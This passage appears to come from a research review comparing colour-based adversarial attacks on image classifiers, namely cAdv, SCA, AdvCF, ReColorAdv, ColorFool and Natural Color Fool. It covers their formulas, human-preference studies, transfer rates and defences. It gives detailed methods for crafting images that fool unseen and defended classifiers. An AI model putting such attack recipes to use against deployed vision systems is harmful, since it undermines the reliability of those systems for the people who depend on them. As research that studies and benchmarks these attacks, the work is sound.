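The results are weaker evidence for the entropy rule. The highest score came from placing hints in all eight clusters, where entropy no longer affects which clusters get them. Placing hints in only the four lowest-entropy clusters did nearly as well, but four random clusters might have too. Comparing the four lowest-entropy clusters with four random ones would test the rule directly.

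Low-entropy clusters may not be the best places for hints. If the network's confident predictions are accurate, it would choose roughly the right colours there without help, and hints might do more good where it is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' finding that hints help most where the error is largest is consistent with this. However, they were restoring photographs, whereas cAdv's hints must also counter an attack that pushes the colours towards a wrong label.

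Much of the realism probably comes from the original colours in the hints. Zhang and colleagues had 28 novices colour greyscale photographs for one minute each, without seeing the originals. They then showed other people the coloured picture and the original for one second each and asked which was artificial. People chose wrongly 30.0% of the time, but only 18.6% when the network worked without hints. These rates are not directly comparable with cAdv's scores because the procedures differ, but the network does not seem very convincing without hints.

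An average close to 0.5 can also hide bad failures. If 94% of the images scored 0.5 and 6% scored 0.1, the mean would be 0.476. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which presents a rival attack, describes cAdv as prone to local colour anomalies because it relies on a colourisation model. The criticism is based on a few example images, but it matches the leaking colours Zhang and colleagues saw. They also found that two different hints on one surface can produce a visible seam, so cAdv can create false edges even though it has no region masks.

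The workers also judged two norm-bounded attacks, BIM and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a very small change that alters the label. Two tables in the paper swap their scores, so it is unclear which of the two looked more realistic. The study did not include ColorFool, though Zhao and colleagues later had people rate both attacks.

Bhattad and colleagues also report that, like ColorFool, their colour and texture attacks work against JPEG compression, feature squeezing and an adversarially trained classifier.

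### SCA's strength for each region

Sun and Pu (2022) return to semantic segmentation in *SCA*. They argue in the abstract that existing unrestricted attacks produce noticeable images that arouse suspicion, and that colour changes can give better image quality. A segmentation network divides the photograph into regions, and the attack changes the colours of each region with a different strength.

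This could usefully refine ColorFool, whose treatment of people is all or nothing. A graded attack might shift a face by 2 units in Lab, a coat by 20 and a wall by 40. The shift on the face would be hard to see but could still help change the label, especially in a close-up portrait.

How well this works depends on how the strengths are set. If each class has a fixed strength, SCA is a longer and more finely graded version of ColorFool's list. If an optimiser raises the strength wherever the classifier is most sensitive, the regions mainly help the attack, and a face could change the most. The abstract is consistent with either design.

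Sun and Pu claim strong attacks and "quite high image quality" compared with existing unrestricted methods. The abstract does not name those methods or give success rates, quality scores or results without the segmentation, so readers cannot check either claim from it.

### Where the idea of a tolerable colour comes from

The three methods would differ in how they treat a photograph of a woman in a red coat who is standing on a lawn and holding a banana. ColorFool keeps her skin and coat unchanged, allows the lawn any colour between green and yellow, and lets the banana turn blue. cAdv would probably let the coat change and try to keep the skin, lawn and banana close to their original colours, provided that none of those three shares a cluster with something less predictable in colour. SCA could change all four by different amounts.

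ColorFool and cAdv both draw on research into colourisation. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues used it to write ColorFool's fixed rules for four classes. cAdv uses a network trained on photographs to make a new estimate for each picture, so it can also protect objects outside those classes, such as the banana.

However, ColorFool's list of sensitive classes is easier to inspect and correct. A researcher who sees a blue dog can add animals to it, as long as the segmentation model recognises them. If cAdv turns a dog blue, the cause could be the entropy estimate, a shared cluster, too few hints on the dog or changes made during the attack. Keeping the original pixels inside a person mask would at least guarantee natural skin colours in cAdv, although some attacks would then fail.

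## Adversarial Color Filter: a colour attack without masks and a human comparison

Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF) applies the same colour curves to every pixel, so it does not need to divide the image into regions. Zhao and colleagues modelled it on the colour curves in photo-editing programs such as Photoshop. They also asked people to compare its images with those from three other colour attacks, ColorFool, cAdv and ReColorAdv.

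### One curve for each colour channel

AdvCF has one curve each for red, green and blue. A curve turns the old amount of its colour into a new amount, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It consists of $K$ straight pieces of equal width, and each piece has an adjustable number, $\theta$, that sets how steeply it rises. If the old amount $v$ falls in piece $k$, the new amount is

$$F(v) = \frac{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_{k-1} + \big(Kv - (k-1)\big)\,\theta_k}{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_K}$$

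When all the $\theta$ values are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal and the image stays the same. Every curve runs from 0 to 1, so pure black and pure white never change.

With four pieces, each piece covers a quarter of the scale and each $\theta$ starts at 0.25. Suppose the attacker doubles the first $\theta$ on the red curve. The total is now 1.25, so the first piece rises by 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 and each of the others by 0.2. A mid-grey wall has a red amount of 0.4 (102 out of 255), which is 60% of the way along the second piece. Its new red amount is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, or 133. The same curve also changes the hedge pixel and a pale skin tone:

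| Pixel | RGB before | RGB after |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 51, 102, 51 | 82, 102, 51 |
| Grey wall | 102, 102, 102 | 133, 102, 102 |
| Pale skin | 204, 153, 128 | 214, 153, 128 |
| White shirt | 255, 255, 255 | 255, 255, 255 |

The hedge turns olive and the wall turns dusty pink, while the skin gets only slightly redder. The size of the shift depends on a pixel's original red value, not on what the pixel shows. Darker skin with a red value of 102 would shift as much as the wall.

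AdvCF always gives pixels of the same colour the same new colour, so it cannot leave the kind of seam that ColorFool leaves when a mask boundary runs through a hedge. Zhao and colleagues argue that the filter keeps colours uniform even when the changes are large. This is certain for identical colours but less certain for nearly identical ones. In the main experiments, they used 64 pieces, each about four steps wide on the 0-to-255 scale, and let each $\theta$ rise to 16 times its starting value. In the most extreme case, one piece would stretch its four steps over a fifth of the scale, which could create visible bands in a smooth sky.

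### Finding the curves

AdvCF is a white-box attack on the seen classifier. It starts with straight curves and measures the gap between the classifier's score for the original label and its highest score for any other label, much as EdgeFool does. The attacker uses the gradient to calculate how each $\theta$ affects the gap. The attacker then takes a step that narrows the gap, resets any $\theta$ that has left the permitted range, and applies the new curves to the original photograph. In the main comparison, the attacker could repeat this process up to 100 times. With 64 pieces in each of three channels, the attacker adjusts only 192 numbers, however large the photograph is.

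An earlier version of the attack, Adversarial Colour Enhancement, had no fixed range. According to Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, it instead applied a penalty when any $\theta$ moved away from its starting value of $1/K$. A fixed range lets researchers vary the attack's strength directly. When Zhao and colleagues widened the range or used more pieces, the success rate rose.

They also replaced the gradient with random draws from the same range, which makes the search more like ColorFool's. Random search was much less successful even with ten times as many trials, and adding pieces to the curve made it even harder to find one that worked. So when ColorFool does worse than a gradient attack, the cause may be its random search rather than its masks.

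A variant of AdvCF steers the image towards the look of an Instagram filter by adding a small penalty for differences from a filtered copy of the photograph. Two real filters, Nashville and Toaster, lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8% respectively. The adversarial versions in the same styles lowered it to 8.7% and 8.5%. The variant is a promising way to make strong colour changes look deliberate, but the user study did not include it.

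AdvCF transferred well without masks. On 600 photographs of privacy-sensitive scenes, images crafted against ResNet50 fooled ResNet18 63.6% of the time and AlexNet 76.5% of the time. The corresponding rates in the ColorFool experiments were 33.4% and 49.1% for ColorFool, and 56.3% and 71.3% for the uniform HSV shift. The photographs and settings differ, so small gaps mean little, but AdvCF's rates are clearly closer to those of the HSV shift, which also recolours the whole image.

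### ReColorAdv's map of colours

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes ReColorAdv, which maps each colour to a new one. The mapping depends on the full colour, so it can make greens bluer and leave greys alone, whereas AdvCF's red curve must treat all pixels with the same amount of red alike.

The attack works in CIELUV, a colour space with one lightness channel and two colour channels, like Lab. It places a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 points in this space and gives each point a new colour. For a colour between grid points, it blends the new values of the eight surrounding points. The attack limits how far any colour may move and adds a penalty when neighbouring points move in different directions. The attacker uses gradients to find a colour mapping that changes the label.

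The grid is coarser for lightness than for the two colour channels because a finer lightness grid sometimes produced odd results. Laidlaw and Feizi give the example of a white car whose light parts turn green and dark parts turn purple. Like AdvCF, ReColorAdv has no information about objects, so a green car on a green lawn has to change colour with the lawn.

### The four-way user study

Zhao and colleagues compared the four attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition. They crafted the adversarial images against Inception-v3 and tested them on four unseen classifiers. A more aggressive attack usually fools more classifiers but looks worse, so they first tuned the attacks until they transferred at rates similar to AdvCF's. They adjusted the colour limit for ReColorAdv and the number of colour clusters with hints for cAdv, and ran ColorFool for up to 500 trials.

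| Attack | Inception-v3 (seen) | AlexNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | Mean transfer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 93.0% | 58.6% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 34.2% | 38.6% |
| ReColorAdv | 90.0% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% | 40.2% |
| ColorFool | 60.2% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 41.9% |
| AdvCF | 88.7% | 62.1% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 30.3% | 39.5% |

The averages are within about three points of each other. ColorFool does much worse on the seen classifier, where the other three attacks benefit from gradients.

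The user study used the 222 photographs on which all four attacks had succeeded against unseen classifiers. It is unclear from the paper whether fooling one of the four unseen classifiers was enough to count as success. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the original photograph at the top of each screen and two adversarial versions side by side below it, all at 224 × 224 pixels. The researchers asked them to imagine sharing the picture on a platform such as Facebook and choose the version they found more visually acceptable.

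Some screens were hidden checks that showed the same adversarial image twice. The researchers used these to score each worker's reliability and kept only the ten most reliable workers' answers for each photograph. That left 262 of the 346 workers.

The table shows how the workers' choices split in each of the six pairings:

| Pairing | First attack chosen | Second attack chosen |
|---|---|---|
| ColorFool against cAdv | 26.0% | 74.0% |
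| ColorFool against ReColorAdv | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| ColorFool against AdvCF | 39.9% | 60.1% |
| AdvCF against cAdv | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| AdvCF against ReColorAdv | 32.9% | 67.1% |
| ReColorAdv against cAdv | 44.3% | 55.7% |

ColorFool lost all three comparisons, and chance is unlikely to explain even the closest one, against AdvCF. Even if the ten workers always agreed about a photograph, so that each photograph counted as one vote, the sampling error would be about 3.3 points. ColorFool's 39.9% is 10.1 points below an even split, about three times that error.

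cAdv and ReColorAdv did well despite unusually aggressive settings. ReColorAdv had three times the colour limit that Laidlaw and Feizi used in their own main experiments. cAdv took hints from two colour clusters, which had looked less realistic than four or eight in its developers' study.

### Why people liked ColorFool less

Zhao and colleagues looked through the images and found two recurring problems with ColorFool, though they don't report how often either occurred. Objects outside its four sensitive classes often had unrealistic colours, and there were visible segmentation errors because the model could not separate objects perfectly. A better segmentation model would fix only the second problem, because ColorFool could still give unrealistic colours to a perfectly segmented object outside the sensitive classes.

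The segmentation errors may also be worse in photographs with unusual colours. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used AdvCF against segmentation models, including PSPNet with a ResNet50 base, a pyramid-pooling network like ColorFool's. PSPNet's score for overlap with the correct regions fell to 27.6% of its original value. An ordinary vintage filter would surely do less damage, since AdvCF's colour changes were chosen to cause errors, but the result shows that these models rely partly on colour to find the regions.

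The researchers say ReColorAdv does well because it limits colour more tightly than brightness, which makes its images look like faded photographs. Laidlaw and Feizi write that their usual setting allows a change of 6 units in lightness and 3 in each colour channel, but their published scaling formula gives 12 for the colour channels. If the code follows the formula, the colour limits are looser than the lightness limit, and the faded look must have another cause.

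Zhao and colleagues found that workers preferred AdvCF to cAdv when AdvCF's colours suited the objects, and preferred cAdv otherwise. ColorFool and AdvCF produced more even colours than cAdv, which left local patches of colour, so evenness alone does not seem to make an image acceptable.

### How far the study supports doing without masks

The study shows that an attack can produce images people prefer to ColorFool's without using semantic masks, since neither ReColorAdv nor AdvCF uses them. It does not show that the masks made ColorFool's images worse, because the researchers did not test any attack both with and without masks. They did not include ColorFool-r, which drops the region rules, or the uniform HSV shift.

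Gradients could account for much of the difference. An attacker who uses gradients to see which colours matter to the classifier can often change the label with a smaller shift, whereas ColorFool has to keep drawing random shifts of increasing size. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes success rates on the seen classifier an unfair comparison, so they match the attacks on transfer instead, but this doesn't equalise the amount of colour change.

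The choice of photographs may also have put ColorFool at a disadvantage. It fooled AlexNet more often than Inception-v3, the classifier it was attacking. If both rates are shares of all 1,000 photographs, at least 94 of its images fooled AlexNet but not Inception-v3. These images presumably had their colours at full strength, and some could have been among the 222 because the study selected photographs by success on unseen classifiers.

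Showing the original at the top also changes what people judge. A lawn changed from green to straw yellow might look normal on its own, but it is obviously different next to the original. The layout therefore favours attacks that stay close to the true colours, especially cAdv, which starts from them. It suits testing whether a photograph's owner, who knows what the scene looked like, would become suspicious, but it is less suitable for testing strangers, who would not see the original.

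When Fazlija and colleagues showed images one at a time, cAdv averaged −1.67 on their realness scale, well below the uniform HSV shift's −1.06. They noticed distinctive patches of colour in cAdv's images. The two studies are hard to compare because Fazlija and colleagues used a hardened target and focused on signs of editing, but cAdv's first place among four attacks does not mean that people would take its images for unedited ones.

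For the same reason, the 30.3% that ColorFool scored against ReColorAdv doesn't measure how many of its images workers found acceptable. Workers had to choose one of the two images even if they liked both or neither, so some of the rejected ColorFool images may have been good enough to post.

Zhao and colleagues were also testing their own method, but their study placed AdvCF third of four, so it was probably not designed to favour it. They expect that semantic constraints tied to particular objects, as in ColorFool, would improve AdvCF. The person-mask experiment suggested for EdgeFool would be one way to test this.

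### A test of NIMA

The same paper gives another reason to prefer human judges to NIMA, on which ColorFool had scored at least as well as unaltered photographs. Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 photographs that contest voters had rated above 5 out of 10 and tried to push their NIMA scores below 5. BIM and another norm-bounded attack succeeded every time, even when no pixel value could change by more than one step out of 255, a change people would not see.

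The two Instagram filters alone pushed only 1.7% and 1.6% of the scores below 5, although their effect was easy to see. AdvCF in the same two styles pushed 25.6% and 39.3% below 5. NIMA is therefore fairly stable under broad colour changes, but changes too small to notice can move its score across the threshold.

### What people remember about colours

ColorFool assumes that people mainly notice unusual colours on people, vegetation, water and sky. Psychologists have long studied a closely related idea, memory colour, which is the colour people expect a familiar object to have. *Memory Color Effect Induced by Familiarity of Brand Logos* lists green grass and blue sky as examples, which supports two of ColorFool's four choices. Its other examples are yellow bananas and red tomatoes, which ColorFool may recolour freely.

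The same article describes an experiment by Bartleson, who asked people to pick the best match from 931 colour samples for each of ten familiar objects, including grass, red brick and beach sand. People remembered grass as greener than it really is and brick as redder, and for eight of the ten objects they chose a more saturated colour than the real one. These results somewhat support ColorFool's generous vegetation rule, since a lawn that is slightly too green may match what people expect. They also cast doubt on the idea that walls can take any colour, because a painted wall can but a purple brick wall would look odd.

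Manufactured objects can have strong memory colours too. *A Bayesian Model of the Memory Colour Effect* describes an experiment with 25 German observers and 14 such objects, including a yellow mailbox, a red fire extinguisher, a blue traffic sign and the purple wrapper of a chocolate bar. The experimenters first confirmed that Germans associate each object with a particular colour. None of the 14 belongs to ColorFool's sensitive classes. A fixed worldwide list of such objects would be difficult to write, because a yellow mailbox is normal in Germany but surprising in Britain.

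*Chromatic adaptation from achromatic stimuli with implied color* cites several studies that have found that an object's typical colour, or memory colour, influences the colour people perceive. It also cites evidence that people recognise scenes better when the objects have their usual colours. An adversarial image should still be recognisable, but an odd colour may make it harder to recognise as well as making it look edited.

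The strength of these effects varies by colour. *The color of fruits in photographs and still life paintings* reports that one experiment with artificial objects found clear effects for blue and yellow, weak ones for orange and brown, and paradoxical ones for red. A possible reason is that daylight varies between blue and yellow. When something looks slightly blue, the viewer has to decide whether the object or the light is blue, and memory can help.

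The article also raises the possibility that people use the familiar colour of skin to judge the lighting in a scene. When AdvCF makes a whole picture warmer, the face and the wall change together, roughly as they would under a warmer lamp. ColorFool's person rule leaves the face unchanged while the wall changes colour, so viewers who rely on skin in this way would be unable to attribute the change to the lighting. This might help explain why workers preferred AdvCF, but none of these studies tested it.

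Viewers may also overlook an odd colour. *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness* cites evidence that people can take more than a minute to spot a large change in an object's colour, even when the object is in the foreground and they are looking straight at it. The paper also reports a study of 66 people and a model that predicts such failures from simple image features and the observer's experience. These studies measure how well people find a difference between two pictures. People might notice a green face much sooner, because they can tell it is wrong without seeing a second picture.

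Overall, the research supports protecting skin, grass and sky, but it doesn't support treating everything outside the four classes as free to change. Water is a less obvious choice because much of its colour comes from the sky, its depth and whatever is floating in it. Bananas, tomatoes, bricks and fire extinguishers seem to be better candidates for protection.

### Run time

Zhao and colleagues measured 40 seconds per image for ColorFool, 15 for both cAdv and ReColorAdv, and 12 for AdvCF, all on the same GPU. They attribute ColorFool's longer time to its random search, which needs many trials. Segmentation probably takes a small part of that time because it runs only once per image.

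With 8 pieces per curve instead of 64, AdvCF took 25% less time, but its success rate was 15% lower. Processing 25 photographs together cut the time to about one second each. Even 40 seconds is hardly a problem for someone altering a single holiday picture. The more important difference is that ColorFool needs only the classifier's label, while the three faster attacks need its gradients.

### Converting images to greyscale

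Zhao and colleagues tested an obvious defence against colour attacks by converting finished adversarial images to greyscale before classifying them. This stopped more of the colour attacks than of the norm-bounded ones, whereas JPEG compression and median filtering stopped more of the norm-bounded ones. Among the colour attacks, greyscale conversion worked least well against ReColorAdv, probably because ReColorAdv relies more on brightness.

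ColorFool should be especially vulnerable to greyscale conversion because it leaves lightness almost unchanged. In the earlier example, an early trial changed the hedge pixel from (51, 102, 51) to (45, 103, 40). With the usual conversion weights, its grey level goes from 81 to 78, so most of the change disappears. The uniform HSV shift, which turned the same pixel into (51, 51, 102), would lower the grey level to 57, which could still affect a greyscale classifier.

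The defence is much weaker if the attacker knows about it. Laidlaw and Feizi trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that convert every image to greyscale, then ran ReColorAdv directly against them. An ordinary colour classifier fell from 92.2% accuracy to 3.0% under attack, and a greyscale one from 88.3% to 4.1%. They conclude that greyscale conversion is not a viable defence. ReColorAdv can change brightness instead of colour. ColorFool cannot, but an attacker could switch to another method.

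### Training on recoloured images

Adversarial training is harder to bypass. Zhao and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 images altered by BIM, which they call I-FGSM, and another on images altered by AdvCF. They measured each network's accuracy under both attacks.

| Test images | No adversarial training | Trained on BIM | Trained on AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.6% | 86.7% | 87.2% |
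| BIM | 7.8% | 49.6% | 5.5% |
| AdvCF | 7.1% | 16.5% | 54.0% |

Each kind of adversarial training helps mainly against its own attack. Training on AdvCF raised accuracy under AdvCF from 7.1% to 54.0% but gave no protection against BIM. Both defended networks lost more than eight points of accuracy on unaltered images. Protection against AdvCF weakened when the attacker used a wider range for $\theta$ or more pieces than were used in training.

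In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments with ReColorAdv, by contrast, a network trained on norm-bounded noise kept 50.6% accuracy under the attack, slightly more than the 45.8% of a network trained on ReColorAdv itself. A network trained with TRADES, which balances accuracy against resistance to bounded noise, kept 59.2%.

The size of the colour changes probably explains much of the contrast. The noise in both sets of training images was limited to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. ReColorAdv's usual limit is about 25 steps in its RGB version, and the CIELUV version allows a similar total change. AdvCF limits only the shape of its curves, and the settings in the training experiment let a pixel value change by up to 120 steps (calculated from the formula). Training on small noise may help against modest colour changes but not large ones. The networks and training methods also differed, so the percentages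 are not directly comparable.

This is consistent with ColorFool's success rate of over 99% on a CIFAR-10 network trained against BIM. A network trained on AdvCF images might resist ColorFool better, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Any protection may be only partial, because AdvCF always gives two identical greys the same new colour, while ColorFool can leave a grey coat unchanged and turn the grey wall behind it pink.

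## Natural Color Fool: choosing realistic colours for each class

Natural Color Fool (NCF), like AdvCF, applies one colour change to the whole photograph. It uses a segmentation model only to choose the target colours. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues introduced the attack in *Natural Color Fool* in 2022. They argue that older colour attacks, to keep images looking natural, restrict their changes so much that few of the images fool unseen classifiers. NCF allows large changes and takes its colours from real photographs.

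### A library of real colours

The colours come from the ADE20K training photographs. For each of the 150 benchmark classes, Yuan and colleagues reduced every example to a palette of its main colours, sorted similar palettes into 20 groups, and picked one example from each group. The library stores that example's colour distribution, the share of its pixels that have each colour. They used a single example because an average of the whole group might not look natural.

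The library therefore holds 3,000 colour distributions. They cover walls, cars and sofas as well as ColorFool's four sensitive classes, and can include the colours of autumn trees and sunsets, which ColorFool's rules push towards green or blue.

Each distribution also reflects the lighting in its photograph, so a white wall under a yellow lamp is recorded as yellow in the library. Some classes are also broad. The benchmark has only one class for animals, so the colours for a terrier may come from a cow. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that 20 distributions per class may be too few to cover all possible colours.

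### From palettes to one colour change

The attack has seven steps:

1. A segmentation model called Swin-T gives every pixel a class, and the attacker works out how much of the image each class fills.
2. For each class, the attacker draws one of its 20 distributions at random.
3. The attacker mixes these distributions in proportion to the areas of the classes.
4. The attacker calculates a colour change that gives the photograph the same average colour and the same spread of colours as the mixture.
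5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until there are 50 versions, and keeps the one for which the seen classifier's highest score for a wrong label exceeds its score for the correct label by the most (or falls short by the least).
6. The attacker uses the seen classifier's gradients to adjust the colour change 15 times.
7. The attacker runs steps 2 to 6 ten times in all and keeps the best result.

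The attacker tries 500 mixtures and takes 150 gradient steps for each photograph. It does not stop when the label changes. In the official code for *Natural Color Fool*, the segmentation finishes before the attack begins, so the search never alters the masks.

Step 4 uses Lab. Let $x$ be the colour of a pixel, $\mu_x$ the average colour of the photograph and $\mu_H$ the average colour of the mixture. The new colour is

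$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T = \Sigma_x^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_x^{1/2}\,\Sigma_H\,\Sigma_x^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_x^{-1/2}$$

$\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_H$ are the covariance matrices of the photograph and the mixture. They describe how much each of the three Lab channels varies and how the channels vary together. Of all the 3 × 3 matrices that give the photograph's colours the same covariance as the mixture, $T$ is the one that moves the colours least on average.

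The formula contains no region mask, so every pixel gets the same nine numbers in $T$ and the same three in the offset, regardless of its class. Natural Color Fool describes the result as approximately replacing each class's colours with those drawn from the library, but the formula only matches the average and spread of colours across the whole image.

### A blue sky and a red car

Suppose 70% of a photograph is blue sky and 30% is a red car. To simplify the arithmetic, this example uses only the b channel (blue to yellow) and treats each object as one flat colour, with the sky at −20 and the car at 40. In a single channel, $T$ is the target spread divided by the original spread.

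| | Sky (70%) | Car (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original b values | −20 | 40 | −2 |
| First draw: paler sky, duller car | −10 | 20 | −1 |
| Result of the first draw | −10 | 20 | −1 |
| Second draw: orange sky, blue car | 40 | −20 | 22 |
| Result of the second draw | 4 | 64 | 22 |

In the first draw, the sky and car are 30 units apart instead of 60, so $T$ is 0.5. The sky moves to 0.5 × (−20 + 2) − 1 = −10 and the car to 20, which are the values drawn.

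The second draw fails. The two colours are again 60 units apart, so $T$ is 1 and every pixel moves 24 units towards yellow. The sky becomes almost neutral instead of orange, and the car becomes more orange instead of blue. The average is right, but the formula does not take into account which colour belongs to which object. With all three channels, $T$ can also turn differences in lightness into differences in colour, but it still cannot make the sky and the car swap colours.

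Each class contributes to the colour mixture in proportion to its area. If a face fills 5% of a picture, the person class supplies only 5% of the mixture, and the face's new colour depends mostly on what surrounds it. NCF therefore does not protect skin the way ColorFool does.

But like AdvCF, NCF cannot leave a seam along a mask boundary, even if the segmentation model labels the car as a boat and 30% of the mixture comes from the wrong class.

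The gradient adjustment in step 6 can change each number in $T$ by up to 0.2. For a pixel that differs from the average by 30 in L, 10 in a and 20 in b, this could shift every channel by up to 12 units, which would be easy to see on its own. Yuan and colleagues report almost no visible difference in a few example images, perhaps because the recolouring in step 4 has already changed the picture so much.

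### Transfer to unseen classifiers

Yuan and colleagues used the same competition dataset of 1,000 photographs as Zhao and colleagues. They count an image as a success if the classifier gives it any label other than the correct one, so photographs that a classifier already mislabels add to the success rates. With ResNet18 as the seen classifier, NCF's success rate on VGG-19 was 72.1%, compared with 46.9% for the uniform HSV shift and 27.8% for ColorFool. VGG-19 mislabels 11.4% of the unaltered photographs.

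| Unseen classifier | Unaltered | ColorFool | Uniform HSV shift | cAdv | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 11.4% | 27.8% | 46.9% | 40.8% | 72.1% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 12.8% | 30.5% | 45.5% | 48.2% | 72.7% |
| ResNet50 | 7.5% | 22.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 66.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 7.9% | 19.8% | 36.5% | 43.0% | 55.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 19.2% | 28.1% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 48.3% |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 13.3% | 35.5% | 44.5% | 34.4% | 53.0% |
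| XCiT-N12 (transformer) | 13.7% | 22.3% | 37.4% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 5.8% | 9.2% | 22.2% | 30.4% | 32.8% |

On ResNet18 itself, NCF succeeded on 92.9% of images, ColorFool on 93.0% and the HSV shift on 93.4%. NCF's advantage is therefore entirely in transfer. Across four seen classifiers, NCF's average transfer was 54.5%, compared with 39.5% for the HSV shift and 27.9% for ColorFool (the last two averages are calculated).

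NCF also did well when the seen classifier was a transformer and the unseen one was a convolutional network. Its images fooled the unseen classifier 59.8% of the time on average, compared with 48.3% for the HSV shift and 35.1% for ColorFool. Results were weaker when both classifiers were transformers, and cAdv sometimes did better than NCF. For example, 32.8% of the images cAdv crafted against ViT-S fooled DeiT-S, compared with 25.9% of NCF's.

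### Defended classifiers

With Inception-v3 as the seen classifier, NCF averaged 48.1% against eleven defences, compared with 38.1% for the HSV shift and 34.8% for ColorFool. The defended classifiers already mislabelled 16.3% of the unaltered photographs on average (calculated).

ColorFool comes much closer to NCF on some of these classifiers. Against one adversarially trained ResNet, the rates were 61.2% for NCF and 57.5% for ColorFool.

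Yuan and colleagues remark that some defences make NCF more successful. VGG-19 mislabelled 57.7% of the NCF images crafted against Inception-v3, and 62.6% after JPEG compression. But JPEG compression also raised its error rate on unaltered photographs by slightly more, from 11.4% to 17.4%. ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds the image with a neural network, raised the error rate by about 16 points on NCF images and 17 on unaltered photographs. The damage these defences do to any image could explain most of the increase in NCF's success.

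Converting the images to greyscale worked much better, lowering NCF's success on VGG-19 from 57.7% to 37.9%, even though it raised errors on unaltered photographs to 26.7%. The gap in error rate between altered and unaltered photographs shrank from 46 points to 11, so NCF must fool VGG-19 mostly by changing colour rather than lightness, although it can change both.

### Library, search and gradients

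Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. In this table, the seen classifier is Inception-v3, and each transfer figure is the average over eight unseen classifiers.

| Version | Inception-v3 (seen) | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 19.2% | 11.1% |
| One random mixture | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Best of 50 mixtures | 51.6% | 34.3% |
| Best of 50, with ten rounds | 66.1% | 38.5% |
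| Best of 50, with gradients | 70.5% | 40.3% |
| Full NCF | 83.8% | 46.8% |
| ColorFool | 84.1% | 29.8% |
| Uniform HSV shift | 78.2% | 39.8% |

A single random mixture, which needs no information from any classifier, raises the average error on unseen classifiers by 15.3 points. The paper describes this version only as selecting random colours for each class, but the colours presumably come from the library. Choosing the best of 50 mixtures adds 8.0 points, and the gradients and repeated rounds together add 12.5. These search steps therefore account for more than half of NCF's effect on unseen classifiers.

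The best of 50 mixtures still transfers less well than the uniform HSV shift, which uses no segmentation, library or gradients. NCF clearly outperforms the HSV shift only when it uses both the gradients and the repeated rounds.

But the gradients achieve little without the library. In another test, the attacker kept the photograph's own colours as the target and could only adjust $T$. The average for five unseen classifiers was 18.7%, compared with 52.0% for full NCF and 11.1% for unaltered photographs (all calculated). A large colour change seems to be necessary, but the test does not show that the change must be realistic, because removing the library also removes most of the colour change.

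NCF's lack of an early stop probably matters too. NCF always finishes its search and keeps the image that the seen classifier gets most wrong, whereas ColorFool accepts the first image that changes the label. None of the tests isolates this difference.

### What segmentation itself contributes

Segmentation gives NCF only a list of classes and their areas. To see how much the choice of model matters, Yuan and colleagues ran the attack with three different ones, using ResNet18 as the seen classifier:

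| Segmentation model | VGG-19 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | ViT-S | Mean transfer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 72.1% | 72.7% | 48.3% | 55.3% | 66.7% | 53.0% | 61.4% |
| OCRNet | 69.1% | 67.1% | 44.2% | 50.6% | 61.1% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| DeepLabv3+ | 68.0% | 68.6% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 62.0% | 54.0% | 57.9% |

Swin-T leads by about three points on average, though it comes last against ViT-S. Some of the gap may be chance. According to the checklist in its published version, *Natural Color Fool* used a fixed random seed for all experiments and reports no error bars, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with different draws. The paper also does not report how accurately each model segmented these photographs, so Swin-T's lead may not come from better segmentation.

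Even with the weakest of the three models, NCF is about 30 points ahead of ColorFool on the same six classifiers. NCF evidently tolerates some disagreement about the masks, as expected from the formula, because moving a boundary by a few pixels hardly changes the areas.

This test does not show what would happen without segmentation, because all three models divide the image into the same 150 classes. The experiment on library size comes a little closer to showing this. Transfer rose quickly as the researchers added classes to the library and levelled off once there were more than 30. If they added the most common classes first, 30 would cover most of the pixels in a typical picture, and the remaining classes could make little difference whether or not their colours were suitable.

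Yuan and colleagues do not report two tests that could show what the classes contribute. The first would skip the segmentation and use the colours of a randomly chosen ADE20K photograph as the target, with the same formula. If the transfer rate stayed the same, the classes would add nothing to the attack's success and could only help by making the images look natural. The second would shuffle the library, so that cars get the colours of trees and skies get those of sofas, and ask people to compare the results.

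### Do the colours look natural?

The paper's main evidence on image quality is NIMA, which hardly distinguishes the attacks. Yuan and colleagues report one score for technical quality and one for aesthetics:

| Images | Technical | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.033 | 4.457 |
| ColorFool | 4.918 | 4.439 |
| Uniform HSV shift | 4.924 | 4.326 |
| NCF | 4.939 | 4.360 |

NCF scores 0.021 points higher than ColorFool on the technical measure and 0.079 lower on the aesthetic one. Neither difference supports the claim that a library of real colours produces better-looking pictures than ColorFool's rules. The researchers did not ask people to rate the images.

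Participants in a study by Fazlija and colleagues found NCF the least realistic of the attacks they rated. Its images averaged −1.69 on the study's realness scale, slightly below cAdv's, while the 61 people in that part of the study gave unaltered photographs an average of 1.03. The researchers describe NCF's colouring as very prominent and often spread across the entire image, which fits an attack that applies one colour change to every pixel.

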